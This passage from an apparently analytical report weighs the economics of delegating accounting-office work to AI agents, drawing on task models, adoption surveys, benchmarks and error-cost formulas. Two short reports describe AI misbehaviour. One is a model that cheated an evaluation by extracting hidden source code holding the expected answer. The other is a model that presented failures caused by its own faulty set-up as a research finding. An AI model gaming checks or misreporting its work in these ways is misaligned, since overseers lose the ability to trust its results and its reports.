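*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) considers jobs in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so that one badly done task spoils the result. The economist Michael Kremer brought this idea into economics in 1993, and its name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Gans and Goldfarb's version, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the time saved on the others and does them better.

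In an invented example, renegotiating with the failing supplier consists of preparing the figures and conducting the talks, and the value of the deal is the product of their qualities. The manager has eight hours, and each hour spent on either part adds 0.1 to its quality. Splitting the time evenly gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If an agent prepares the figures at a quality of 0.3, the manager can spend all eight hours on the talks and reach 0.8 there, which raises the value to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, 50% more than before. A manager who compared task by task would refuse the agent's help and miss this gain, because the agent's 0.3 is worse than the manager's own 0.4.

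The same agent could also conduct the talks, again at 0.3. Using it for both tasks would give 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, the worst result. Automating the preparation has raised the standard that an agent must meet in the talks from 0.4 to 0.8. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks are complements in this way, exposure scores overstate how many workers AI will displace, and a worker's income can rise because the remaining task becomes more valuable. They also show that firms may have to automate several tasks together or none, even if the machines improve gradually. Their conclusions depend on the worker having something useful to do with the time saved, which a clerk whose whole job is matching invoices would not have.

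In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) treat work as a sequence of steps and allow AI to do several neighbouring steps in a row, with a person checking only the last output. Adding a step to this chain makes it more likely to fail but requires no extra checking, whereas giving the step to a person breaks the chain and adds another point where someone has to check the work.

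Tracing the $14,300 discrepancy could involve three steps: collecting the records, comparing them, and drafting an explanation. Suppose a clerk can collect the records in 10 minutes, and the agent succeeds at the three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. Checking the agent's output takes 12 minutes, and the agent tries again if the output is wrong. The expected checking time is 12 minutes divided by the probability that the whole chain succeeds.

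| Arrangement | Clerk's expected time |
|---|---|
| Clerk collects the records; agent compares and drafts | 10 + 12/(0.8 × 0.9) = 26.7 minutes |
| Agent does all three steps | 12/(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 18.5 minutes |
| Agent collects and compares; clerk must telephone the supplier; agent drafts | 12/(0.9 × 0.8) + 12/0.9 = 30 minutes, plus the call |

If collecting the records were a separate task, it should stay with the clerk, because checking even a perfect agent's output would take 12 minutes and save only 10 minutes of work. As part of the chain, the step is worth automating once the agent succeeds at it more than 62.5% of the time. Improving the agent therefore doesn't change who collects the records until its success rate passes that threshold. Demirer and colleagues expect such jumps throughout the economy, with long periods in which better AI changes little. Shahidi, who co-wrote the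 paper, also warned in Burnham's *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs* that if one step in a chain is very hard for the AI, "that single task is going to undermine the entire operation".

In the last row of the table, a step that needs a person falls in the middle. Demirer and colleagues illustrate this problem by comparing lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer's research, slides and examples all come before the class, so AI can do them in one run. A tutor does similar work between a student's questions, and each question breaks the chain. The comparison resembles Thompson's distinction between sequential and reciprocal interdependence. It suggests that the renegotiation would be hard to automate even if an agent could do most of its steps.

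To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined O*NET tasks with Eloundou's exposure ratings and Anthropic's records of which tasks people did with Claude. The steps people gave to AI tended to be next to one another. Among occupations with the same share of exposed steps, those whose exposed steps were scattered used AI for fewer of them. People were also more likely to give AI a particular kind of step in occupations where AI did the neighbouring steps. The main weakness is that a language model supplied the order of the steps in each occupation, so the results depend partly on how well that order matches the way people work.

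The two models imply that a simple exposure score can be wrong in either direction. It will be too high for a task that a person does better when relieved of other work, or for one whose steps are scattered. It will be too low for a step that nobody would automate alone but that lies between two steps an agent already does. In the accounts office, a clerk does such a step when confirming a supplier's new bank account, after one agent reads the letter and before another updates the record.

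### Where people and firms use agents

How well practice matches these predictions depends on how automation is measured. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message. In a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who had built their own products on Claude, nearly half were for software engineering. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few per cent at most.

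In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) report interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, conducted between April and November 2025. Of those surveyed, 86 had a system in production or in a pilot. Of the 69 who gave a field of use, 48% named technology, 44% finance and banking, and 42% corporate services; some named more than one.

The two estimates of finance's share of agent use, a few per cent and nearly half, may both be right, because the first counts actions and the second counts systems. A coding agent can edit and test files hundreds of times in one project, whereas an agent that matches an invoice might take five actions. Counting actions therefore gives more weight to software, while counting systems ignores how much people use each one. Neither sample is representative, since Anthropic sees only its own customers, and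 Pan and colleagues recruited mostly through AI events and professional networks. In the survey of finance teams mentioned earlier, many more ran AI in accounts payable than were set up to do so at scale, which also suggests that use in finance is widespread but often small in scale.

#### Tasks ahead of the models and tasks behind them

Software development is where automation has most exceeded the older forecasts. Under the 2003 classification, it is non-routine work with information, which computers were expected to assist, and Frey and Osborne rated it among the occupations least likely to be automated. Automation was also still extending to more valuable programming tasks in 2026. Anthropic estimated from about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, that the value of the typical task rose by about 25% between October 2025 and April 2026, judging by what freelancers charge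 for similar work.

Writing is also a leading use of AI. In the June 2026 Index, Anthropic classified the outputs of conversations in its chat product and in Cowork, its agent for general office work. Of the work conversations, 20% produced documents and reports, 9% explanations and 7% draft emails. Few of these tasks have rules that anyone could write down. Use is also spreading to more kinds of task. The Decoder reports that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic on Claude's website in the February 2026 data, down from 24% three months earlier.

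Firms have handed less record-keeping to agents than economic models predict, at least in these data. Matching invoices is routine in both Perrow's sense and the economists', and the assignment rule favours the agent by five to one in the example above, yet finance accounts for only a small share of agents' actions. Part of this gap may arise because ordinary software with written rules has matched invoices for years, which records of language model use don't capture. Anthropic (2025) found that office and administrative tasks made up a larger share of use among its business customers than on its website. Businesses handed over a task with little back-and-forth in 77% of their use, compared with about half on the website.

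Pan and colleagues offer a better explanation of why software came first. A compiler and a set of tests can show within minutes whether a coding agent's work runs. Most of the other agents they studied had no such quick check. A team whose agent helped clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment learned of mistakes through financial losses and delays for patients. How hard it is to check the work seems to predict adoption at least as well as how routine the work is, but the basic rule leaves this out.

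#### How much firms hand over

Most of the agents Pan and colleagues studied had little freedom. Teams in 16 of the 20 interviews had fixed the sequence of subtasks in advance. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. People checked the output in 74% of cases, though only 31 respondents answered that question. About half of the systems served the company's own employees, and teams told the interviewers they started there because mistakes would do less harm. These figures describe 2025, and agents can now work alone for much longer.

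Agent use looks similarly cautious in Anthropic's sample from late 2025 and early 2026. About 80% of actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions from what it could see of each one, so it may have missed a person who checked the work later. The 0.8% is a share of actions rather than tasks, and a task that takes a hundred actions could easily include one that nobody can undo.

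Anthropic found that people were less involved in harder work. They had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of actions on the most complex. One explanation, from the chain model, is that approving every step takes more effort as the number of steps grows, so people stop doing it. Experienced users may also account for some of the difference, since they trust the agent more and probably give it harder tasks.

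How much people delegate also depends on the product. In the June 2026 Index, writing a blog post took a median of 13 rounds of conversation in chat and Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. About two-thirds of the overall difference in autonomy between the products came from people delegating more of the same tasks, and a gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model. A forecast based only on the task would miss this difference. The accounts office might keep a clerk in charge of every payment when using one supplier's software, but hardly involve the clerk when using another's.

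#### What workers want automated

Employees' wishes are another possible predictor, but they don't match use well. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs, and asked 52 AI experts what agents could do. Workers favoured automating 46% of the tasks, even after thinking about job loss and how much they enjoyed the work. Their most common reason was to free time for more valuable work. But the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for just over 1% of use on Claude's website at the time.

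Workers' wishes probably affect how smoothly a firm introduces an agent more than whether it introduces one. They are also weak evidence of which tasks are safe to delegate. As Lynch found among librarians, people's answers about routine work can reflect how much they like it, and a clerk tired of checking bank details by telephone may want to give up that safeguard first.

Experienced workers' views on AI capability deserve more attention. In Anthropic's survey, people with at least 15 years in work estimated that AI could do a smaller share of their tasks than people in their first year did, by about 10 percentage points. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned work that needs judgement and knowledge of the context. Experienced workers may have self-serving reasons for their lower estimates, but they may also know about exceptions that newcomers haven't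 yet met.

#### Firms in late 2026

The most recent evidence suggests that the larger changes come when firms rearrange work around agents. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles. The chain model predicts such reorganisation in the long run, when firms can redraw the boundaries between jobs. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* argues that once some tasks disappear, the remaining ones may expand or new ones may replace them, so the job does not necessarily shrink to match. However, all 58 companies were Anthropic customers, so the sample would exclude companies that had tried agents and given up.

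Anthropic is an extreme case. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August its interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. An AI company is not a typical employer, but any firm that used agents this heavily would face the same limits on human review. As agents get cheaper, human review becomes the expensive part of the process, and removing it is the cheapest way to speed things up.

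### The cost of errors

The assignment rule does not account for the consequences of errors. A_K(i) measures how much work the agent completes, and a wrong payment takes as little time as a right one. The newer models include some of these consequences. In the O-ring model, poor quality reduces the value of the output, and in the chain model, a failed attempt takes time. But Demirer and colleagues assume that the checker recognises every failure before the work leaves the office and that the agent can always try again. Neither model includes errors that do damage worth many times the value of the task, or that harm people outside the firm.

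For matching invoices, this omission is tolerable. On the figures used earlier, the agent's extra mismatches would cost $10,000 a year, so the company would still save $30,000 of the original $40,000. The omission matters more for changes to bank details. Suppose a clerk spends 15 minutes on each change, at a cost of $7.50, and an agent does it for $1. With 100 changes a year, the agent saves the company $650, so the rule favours using it. But in the earlier example, the company could expect to lose $13,000 a year through the agent's wrong payments, which is 20 times the saving.

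Firms evidently know this, since several of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed started with read-only access and internal users. Their caution helps to explain why adoption lags behind exposure. But a firm has less reason to be cautious about losses that fall on others, and it could not tell from its own costs how large those losses might be.

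## Does routine work still mark the limit of what AI agents can do?

For most of the history of computing, routine work in the economists' sense marked the limit, because people can do many things without being able to state the rules they follow. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of recognising a familiar face without being able to say how. In 2014 David Autor named this Polanyi's paradox. Machines therefore seemed likely to take over only the work whose rules people could write down, leaving people the work that required judgement.

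### Learning without stated rules

A language model avoids this problem by first learning to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of human writing. Much of that writing relied on skills the writers could not have described, such as turning down a request tactfully, and the model picks up some of the skill from the text. Autor had already seen machine learning as a possible way around the paradox, though in 2014 he found its results inconsistent.

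Developers then improve the model through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a person or a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This can work even when nobody knows how to solve the problem, as long as a person or a program can recognise a solution. A program can run tests on code or compare a mathematical answer with the correct one in seconds and at very little cost.

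One hypothesis is therefore that agents succeed where developers can get automatic feedback that gives high scores only to good results. If so, agents should do better at much of the work in Perrow's engineering cell, including programming and mathematics, than at some routine office work. Nearly every problem in those two fields is new, but developers can use logic or a test to check whether an answer is right. Office workers may discover a mistake only weeks later, in private records that no developer sees.

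The accounts office's five tasks differ a good deal in this respect.

| Task | How anyone finds out whether the result was right | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Matching invoices | The documents agree, or the supplier or warehouse complains | Minutes to weeks |
| Changing bank details | The supplier reports a missing payment | Weeks |
| Tracing a discrepancy | The items found add up to $14,300 and the records confirm them | Minutes |
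| Judging an odd request | The real supplier gets in touch, or the money disappears | Days, or never |
| Renegotiating | The supplier survives or fails, but nobody learns what other terms would have done | Months, or never |

Tracing the discrepancy resembles a mathematics problem, because the answer is hard to find but easy to check. The hypothesis predicts that an agent will do relatively well at it, although the office would normally give it to an experienced member of staff. It predicts that an agent will do worse at changing bank details, even though a new clerk could make the change. Typing the number is trivial, but the task also requires spotting a good forgery, and an agent gets very little practice at that if the only signal is a complaint several weeks later. A developer could provide more practice by building a simulated office with planted forgeries, so the supply of feedback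 depends partly on how much someone is willing to spend.

### The jagged frontier

The tasks that are hard for AI are not always the ones that are hard for people. The best-known evidence is a 2023 experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. On tasks such as developing ideas for a new product, the consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and produced better results. On a business problem that required them to combine a spreadsheet with interview notes, they were 19 percentage points less likely than the consultants without it to reach the right answer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the uneven boundary between tasks that AI can and cannot do well the "jagged technological frontier".

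GPT-4 and the list of things it could not do are long out of date, but the lesson for delegation has lasted better. Holmström (2026) argues in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* that an agent's success at one step of a process is weak evidence that it will succeed at the next, and that fluent output makes failures harder to notice. An agent's good record at matching invoices is therefore a poor guide to how it would handle bank details, even though both tasks use the same supplier records and perhaps the same screens.

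AI capabilities were still uneven in late 2026, and a model could do better on very hard problems than on ordinary computer work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the model of that name in September, reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems that would defeat most mathematicians. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software, OpenAI reports 72.6%, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The company's examples of what the model can do on a computer include filling out online forms and updating customer records.

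The feedback hypothesis predicts this order, but the order is only weak evidence for it. Test makers choose how hard their tests are, so 98% on one and 72.6% on another are not directly comparable. Programs can also mark much computer work automatically, by checking whether the right entry ended up in the right place. Agents may instead do worse at it because they have to read crowded screens and keep track of long sequences of clicks.

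### Testing the feedback hypothesis

A better test is to compare similar work marked in different ways. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, mostly uses self-contained software tasks that a program can mark. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when their work was marked as a whole instead of on what an algorithm could score. One would expect this drop if training had mainly improved what automatic tests can measure.

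METR has since added tasks that depend more on judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new tests of AI models, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they were improving at this kind of work too. On the design task, newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

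Some evidence goes against the hypothesis, at least in its simple form. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 167. Programs can easily mark work in both subjects, so the difference must have some other cause, perhaps what each company chose to train for. Writing is harder for the hypothesis to explain, because people use AI for so much of it even though no program can reliably judge how good a report is. Models seem to have learned to write largely from examples and people's ratings, so plenty of good examples can apparently make up for a shortage of automatic feedback.

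OpenAI published results from inside the company in the November instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), a series on how agents are changing its research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. Watching a training run sounds closer to routine work, and writing complex code closer to engineering, so the old ranking of routine work as easier for agents held here. One possible reason is that passing a test is only part of what a company wants from code in a large existing system. If so, the feedback was easy to get but not reliable enough.

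Automatic marking can also go wrong because agents learn to exploit it. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR warned that its estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it treated such attempts. An agent that has learned to satisfy a checker may be a particular problem in an accounts office, where an invoice can match the paperwork even though nobody delivered the goods.

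Overall, the evidence supports the hypothesis as a rough guide. But it is weaker than it looks, because the tasks that are easy to mark are also the easiest for researchers to turn into benchmarks.

### Tests that resemble paid work

Several groups have tried to avoid this problem by having people judge complete pieces of work. Their results range from almost total failure to near parity with experts, largely because the groups apply different standards.

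The Remote Labor Index has the hardest standard. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety collected real projects from freelance platforms, many of them in design, video, architecture and audio, and human evaluators decide whether a client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of projects at the launch in late 2025, and that the figure was still below 5% in mid-2026. Stronger models have come out since. The low score partly reflects the kind of project, since an agent that cannot properly inspect a video or a 3D model will struggle however good its judgement is.

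GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, is closer to office work. It covers 44 occupations, and professionals compare a model's output with an expert's without knowing which is which. In the first results, the best model did at least as well as the expert in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025 OpenAI was reporting 71% for GPT-5.2, which several generations of models have since overtaken. The tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, which removes much of what makes a job difficult. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticises GDPval for choosing its subjects by their share of the economy, and favours fields such as chip design where the best models will matter most. That objection is reasonable for someone tracking the most advanced models, but broad coverage of ordinary occupations is an advantage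 when deciding what an accounts office can delegate.

Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work falls between these two. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, and staff marked each output against a list of requirements (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). No model met the employee standard in October or November, but the November scores differed widely. Hong found that Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements on average and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

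An agent can score 82% without passing any task when each task has many requirements. If it has an independent 82% chance of meeting each of ten requirements, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time (0.82^10 = 0.137). Epoch's choice of tasks also explains part of the result. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that AI can already do will always make it look less capable of the whole job.

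In the October round, models also did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones, such as working out a house style from examples. This fits the feedback hypothesis, but 11 tasks from one research group are a small sample.

### Average success and consistency

Suppose an agent matches 95% of invoices correctly. If the 5% it gets wrong are always credits from a previous quarter, the office can make a rule to send those credits to a clerk, but it cannot write such a rule if the agent is equally likely to fail on any invoice.

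METR's best-known measure is an average of this kind. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent succeeds half the time. In a March 2026 note on its methods, METR (2026) sets out the formula for other success rates:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For example, if h is eight hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on two-hour tasks, but reaches 99% only on tasks of about five minutes. An accounts office would want a success rate of at least 99% for payments, but METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

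#### How errors compound

One reason for the steep fall is that long tasks have many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, failures are independent, and nobody corrects them, the chance of completing n steps is p^n. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% therefore raises an agent's chance of completing 100 steps from about 37% to about 90%. A small improvement in each step can make a long task practical quite suddenly.

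Real agents often do better than this formula implies because they notice and repair mistakes. An agent that gets 1% of steps wrong but fixes nine out of ten of its errors has an effective success rate of 99.9% per step, so it completes 100-step tasks about 90% of the time. Uneven difficulty also raises the completion rate. Suppose that in nine tasks out of ten every step is certain to succeed, and in the tenth each step succeeds 90% of the time. The average is still 99% per step, but the agent completes 90% of the 100-step tasks and almost none of the rest.

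Agents can also do worse than the formula, because one mistake can spoil the steps after it. In Epoch's October round, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in an experiment on other models, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone reading only the conclusion would have had little reason to suspect the set-up. In July 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* described a related weakness in Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments. Agents could answer a single finance question but then fail to carry the answer through gathering data, checking and writing a report. The models tested, which are now out of date, had a pass rate of 26.2% overall and 2.6% on the hardest tier.

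OpenAI's internal results suggest that task length is a weaker guide in real work than the formula implies. Udinmwen reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If failures came at a constant rate, an agent that succeeded on half of three-hour tasks would succeed on 80% of tasks lasting about 58 minutes. But figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) put the length at which OpenAI's agents reach 80% at only about 12 minutes. Some short tasks must therefore be failing for reasons other than their length. Naam acknowledges the objection that employees may have given agents some impossible tasks, which would make the agents look less reliable than they are.

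Naam's larger claim is that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do at work. He estimates that benchmark scores imply an 80% horizon for OpenAI's models 33 times as long as the one OpenAI finds internally, and that the ratio for Google's models is 41. The exact ratios depend on a doubtful conversion of a general index into hours, but even a ratio of five would be enough to mislead a manager who chose tasks from a benchmark chart.

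#### What happens on repeated runs

Researchers have published few measurements of consistency, and those cover older models. METR gives figures for GPT-5, from August 2025, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR now runs each task six times. If each run were an even coin toss, all six would agree on only 3% of tasks, so agreement on two-thirds is far more than chance would produce.

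An earlier test came closer to office work. In *τ-bench* (2024), Yao and colleagues had agents deal with a shop's simulated customers while following its rules. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the tasks on a single attempt, but just under 25% on every one of eight attempts. If its failures had been spread randomly across tasks, it would have completed only about 2% on all eight. So a large share of its failures were again predictable from the task, though far from all.

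By running an agent several times on old cases, an office can find many of the tasks it always fails and keep those for people. Tasks the agent fails only sometimes are more dangerous, because it can pass a trial and then fail the next week on a nearly identical case. Running the agent twice and comparing the answers would expose some of these failures, but not those where it gives the same wrong answer each time.

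### Which of Perrow's dimensions still predicts capability

Analysability still predicts what agents can do if we change its meaning slightly. For a system that learns, a known procedure matters less than whether somebody can reliably recognise a correct result. The two usually go together, but many problems in research mathematics have definite answers and no known procedure for finding them. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division in the company's own research. Agents carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

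The number of exceptions in a task predicts much less than it used to about whether an agent can do it. Almost every programming task is new in some way, and programming is one of the things agents do best. Exceptions still cause trouble when the agent lacks the background to recognise them. METR compares its tests to work for a new employee or a freelancer who knows nothing about the project. Such a newcomer lacks the knowledge of a clerk who remembers that one supplier always bills freight separately. A better model will not have this information either unless somebody writes it down or gives the agent access to the history.

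Descriptions of what agents can do also go out of date within months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced time horizons, estimated the leading model's at about 50 minutes in March 2025. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that the figure would be 24 hours at the end of that year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that by early March the estimate for a new model had already reached about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66, and her forecast looked much too low. Long time horizons were also becoming hard to measure. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in its January test suite, and by May it was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

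Newsroom America reports that horizons double every four months in METR's original chart. At that rate, a year-old map of what agents can do would understate their horizons by a factor of eight. Progress on judgement is slower, or at least harder to measure, so the order of tasks will probably stay accurate for longer than the scores. The least reliable part of such a map is any list of tasks that agents "cannot do".

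The accounts office could update its own record of what the agent can do by saving 50 solved cases, including old discrepancies and known forgeries, and running the agent on each one several times whenever the software supplier changes the model. Holmström recommends renewing an agent's permission to act after the same kind of change. The test would show whether the new model had lost an ability the office relied on, but even 50 successes out of 50 would be compatible with failure on about 6% of similar cases.

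## When does delegation pay once errors and checking are counted?

The basic assignment rule compares what an agent and a clerk cost per finished piece of work. Once errors count too, the agent is cheaper on average when

a + e_A × L < h + e_H × L.

Here, a is the agent's running cost per case, h is the clerk's cost per case, e_A and e_H are their respective chances of getting a case wrong, and L is the loss from one error. The comparison uses only averages, so a task can pass it and still have a worst case that the company could not survive.

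### Two tasks with the same error rates

New round figures for the accounts office show how much depends on L. For both matching invoices and changing bank details, the agent gets 2% of cases wrong and costs almost nothing to run, while the clerk gets 1% wrong and costs $5 a case. An invoice error still costs $50, but a wrong account number now costs $200,000, because the supplier is large and several payments go out before it complains.

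| | Matching an invoice | Changing bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from one error | $50 | $200,000 |
| Expected cost with the agent | 2% × $50 = $1 | 2% × $200,000 = $4,000 |
| Expected cost with the clerk | $5 + 1% × $50 = $5.50 | $5 + 1% × $200,000 = $2,005 |

The agent makes twice as many mistakes as the clerk, but it is still much cheaper for invoices because it saves $5 of labour per invoice and its extra errors cost only 50 cents. For bank details, the same $5 saving brings $2,000 of extra expected loss. The clerk becomes the cheaper choice when the loss per error exceeds $500, which is $5 divided by the one-percentage-point difference in error rates. A manager can often tell whether an error would cost more or less than $500 without measuring anything.

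The error rates are harder to know because the office changes bank details only 100 times a year, so a 1% rate and a 2% rate differ by one mistake a year. If the agent's true rate were 0.5%, as in the earlier example, its expected cost without checking would be $1,000, less than the clerk's.

### One task or every task

On these figures the company should give the agent one task and not the other. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result about when a person should let an AI system decide on their behalf. The system may have more accurate beliefs than the person, different values, and options that the person lacks, which they call its reach.

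Universal delegation means being willing to hand over any decision. It is rational only if a person who learned the system's exact beliefs and values would agree with its preferences between options. This agreement must be near-perfect because even a small difference in values will lead to the wrong choice in some possible decisions.

Narrow delegation requires much less. In one of their examples, a person who thinks rain is 50% likely can leave a bet on it to a forecaster who always announces either 60% or 40%. The forecaster is too cautious, since it always rains after a forecast of 60% and never after one of 40%. If the bet costs 55 cents and pays $1 when it rains, the person would decline it, but the forecaster accepts on exactly the days when it rains. If the bet costs 90 cents, the forecaster always declines, even when rain is certain. A person who knew the forecast and the forecaster's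 record would overrule that decision on rainy days, but the person deciding alone would also have declined, so delegating loses nothing. It is therefore rational to delegate bets on rain at any price, even though the person and the forecaster would disagree about some of them.

The example concerns beliefs, but Herrmann and colleagues extend the reasoning to values. A person can rationally delegate to a system with somewhat different values if the system's expected loss over the decisions likely to come up is no greater than the person's own. If the system can take different actions from the person, the comparison has to cover the decisions each would actually face. In the accounts office, for example, only the agent can overwrite all 400 account numbers at once.

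The model assumes that both parties pursue their goals consistently, which Herrmann and colleagues admit is rarely true of AI systems. It still explains why success at matching invoices justifies giving an agent more invoices but not the rest of the office's work. They also note that trial and error is less useful as the stakes rise. On the figures above, errors in a month's trial on about 1,700 invoices would cost roughly $1,700, while one mistake in a trial with bank details would cost $200,000.

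### Adding a check

Where trial and error is too expensive, the company can have someone check each result before it takes effect. Let the check cost k and have a catch rate of c, which is the share of the agent's errors it finds before they cause harm. If a clerk redoes the cases it catches, the expected cost of delegation becomes

a + k + e_A × [(1 − c) × L + c × (h + e_H × L)].

The first term in the square brackets is the loss from undetected errors. The second is the cost of having the clerk redo the rest, allowing for the chance that the clerk also makes a mistake.

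Suppose checking a change of bank details costs $20, for 40 minutes of a clerk's time at $30 an hour, spent mostly on reaching the supplier through a telephone number the company already had. With a catch rate of 90%, the expected cost of delegation is 20 + 0.02 × (0.1 × 200,000 + 0.9 × 2,005), or about $456, compared with $2,005 for the clerk. With a catch rate of 40%, it is about $2,436, so the company would do better to leave the task with the clerk. The two options cost the same at a catch rate of about 51%.

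The cost of a check hardly matters for bank details, because a check that catches 90% of errors is worth up to $3,564 compared with letting the agent's changes through unchecked. For an invoice, the same check is worth up to 80 cents, which pays for 96 seconds of the clerk's time.

But comparing the agent's $456 with the clerk's $2,005 is not quite fair, because only the agent's work is checked. The same check on the clerk's changes would cut the clerk's cost to about $243. With the check in place, each percentage point of errors costs about $218, so an agent that saves $5 of labour is worth using only if it is almost exactly as accurate as the clerk, or better. A company that introduced the agent and the telephone check together might easily credit the agent with savings that came from the check.

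The formula also somewhat understates the cost of delegation. It assumes that the check never rejects a correct change, and that the clerk is as accurate on the cases the agent got wrong as on any others, though those cases are probably harder than average. If the clerk got 10% of them wrong, delegation with a 90% catch rate would cost about $780 instead of $456.

### Which tasks are easy to check

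Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task, several of which correspond to terms in the formula. Criticality is the size of L. Complexity and uncertainty tend to raise e_A. Verifiability determines k and c. Reversibility lowers L if somebody notices the error in time. The accounts office's tasks differ on all of these.

| Task | Can someone check the result before it takes effect? | Can the company undo it? | Criticality |
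|---|---|---|---|
| Matching invoices | Yes, against the documents | Usually, by correcting the next payment | Low |
| Changing bank details | Yes, by calling the supplier | Easily before the next payment, often not after it | High |
| Tracing a discrepancy | Yes, by adding up the items | Yes, by reversing the ledger entry | Low |
| Judging an odd request | Partly, by calling the supplier | Not once an advance payment has gone to an impostor | High |
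| Renegotiating | Hardly, since nobody knows what other terms were possible | Not after both sides sign | High |

Two other characteristics, contextuality and subjectivity, help explain why the last two tasks are difficult. Contextuality is how much history and background a task requires. Giving an agent fifteen years of a supplier's emails might help it recognise an odd message, but would also expose more private information. Subjectivity is how much success depends on preference. When it is high, people may not agree on what counts as an error.

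Tomašev and colleagues propose delegating a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, expensive or complex to verify, the delegator should keep splitting the task until each part can be verified with an available check. In the renegotiation, a manager could have an agent search for other makers of the heating element and forecast what higher prices would cost, while the manager decides what to concede.

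The rule adds work, because every split creates another result to check. In the chain model described earlier, firms save time by checking only the last of several steps. Splitting makes sense where an undetected error would do serious damage, as with bank details, and wastes time where it would do little. Every part can also pass its check while the whole task fails, for example if the search for other makers leaves out the safety certificate that production needs.

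Because of this overhead, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that short, predictable tasks with little at stake should skip the formal process. For high-stakes work, rigorous monitoring may cost so much that using a person is cheaper. The bank-details example comes close to this, since the $20 check costs four times as much as the labour the agent saves.

### Why a clerk might not check

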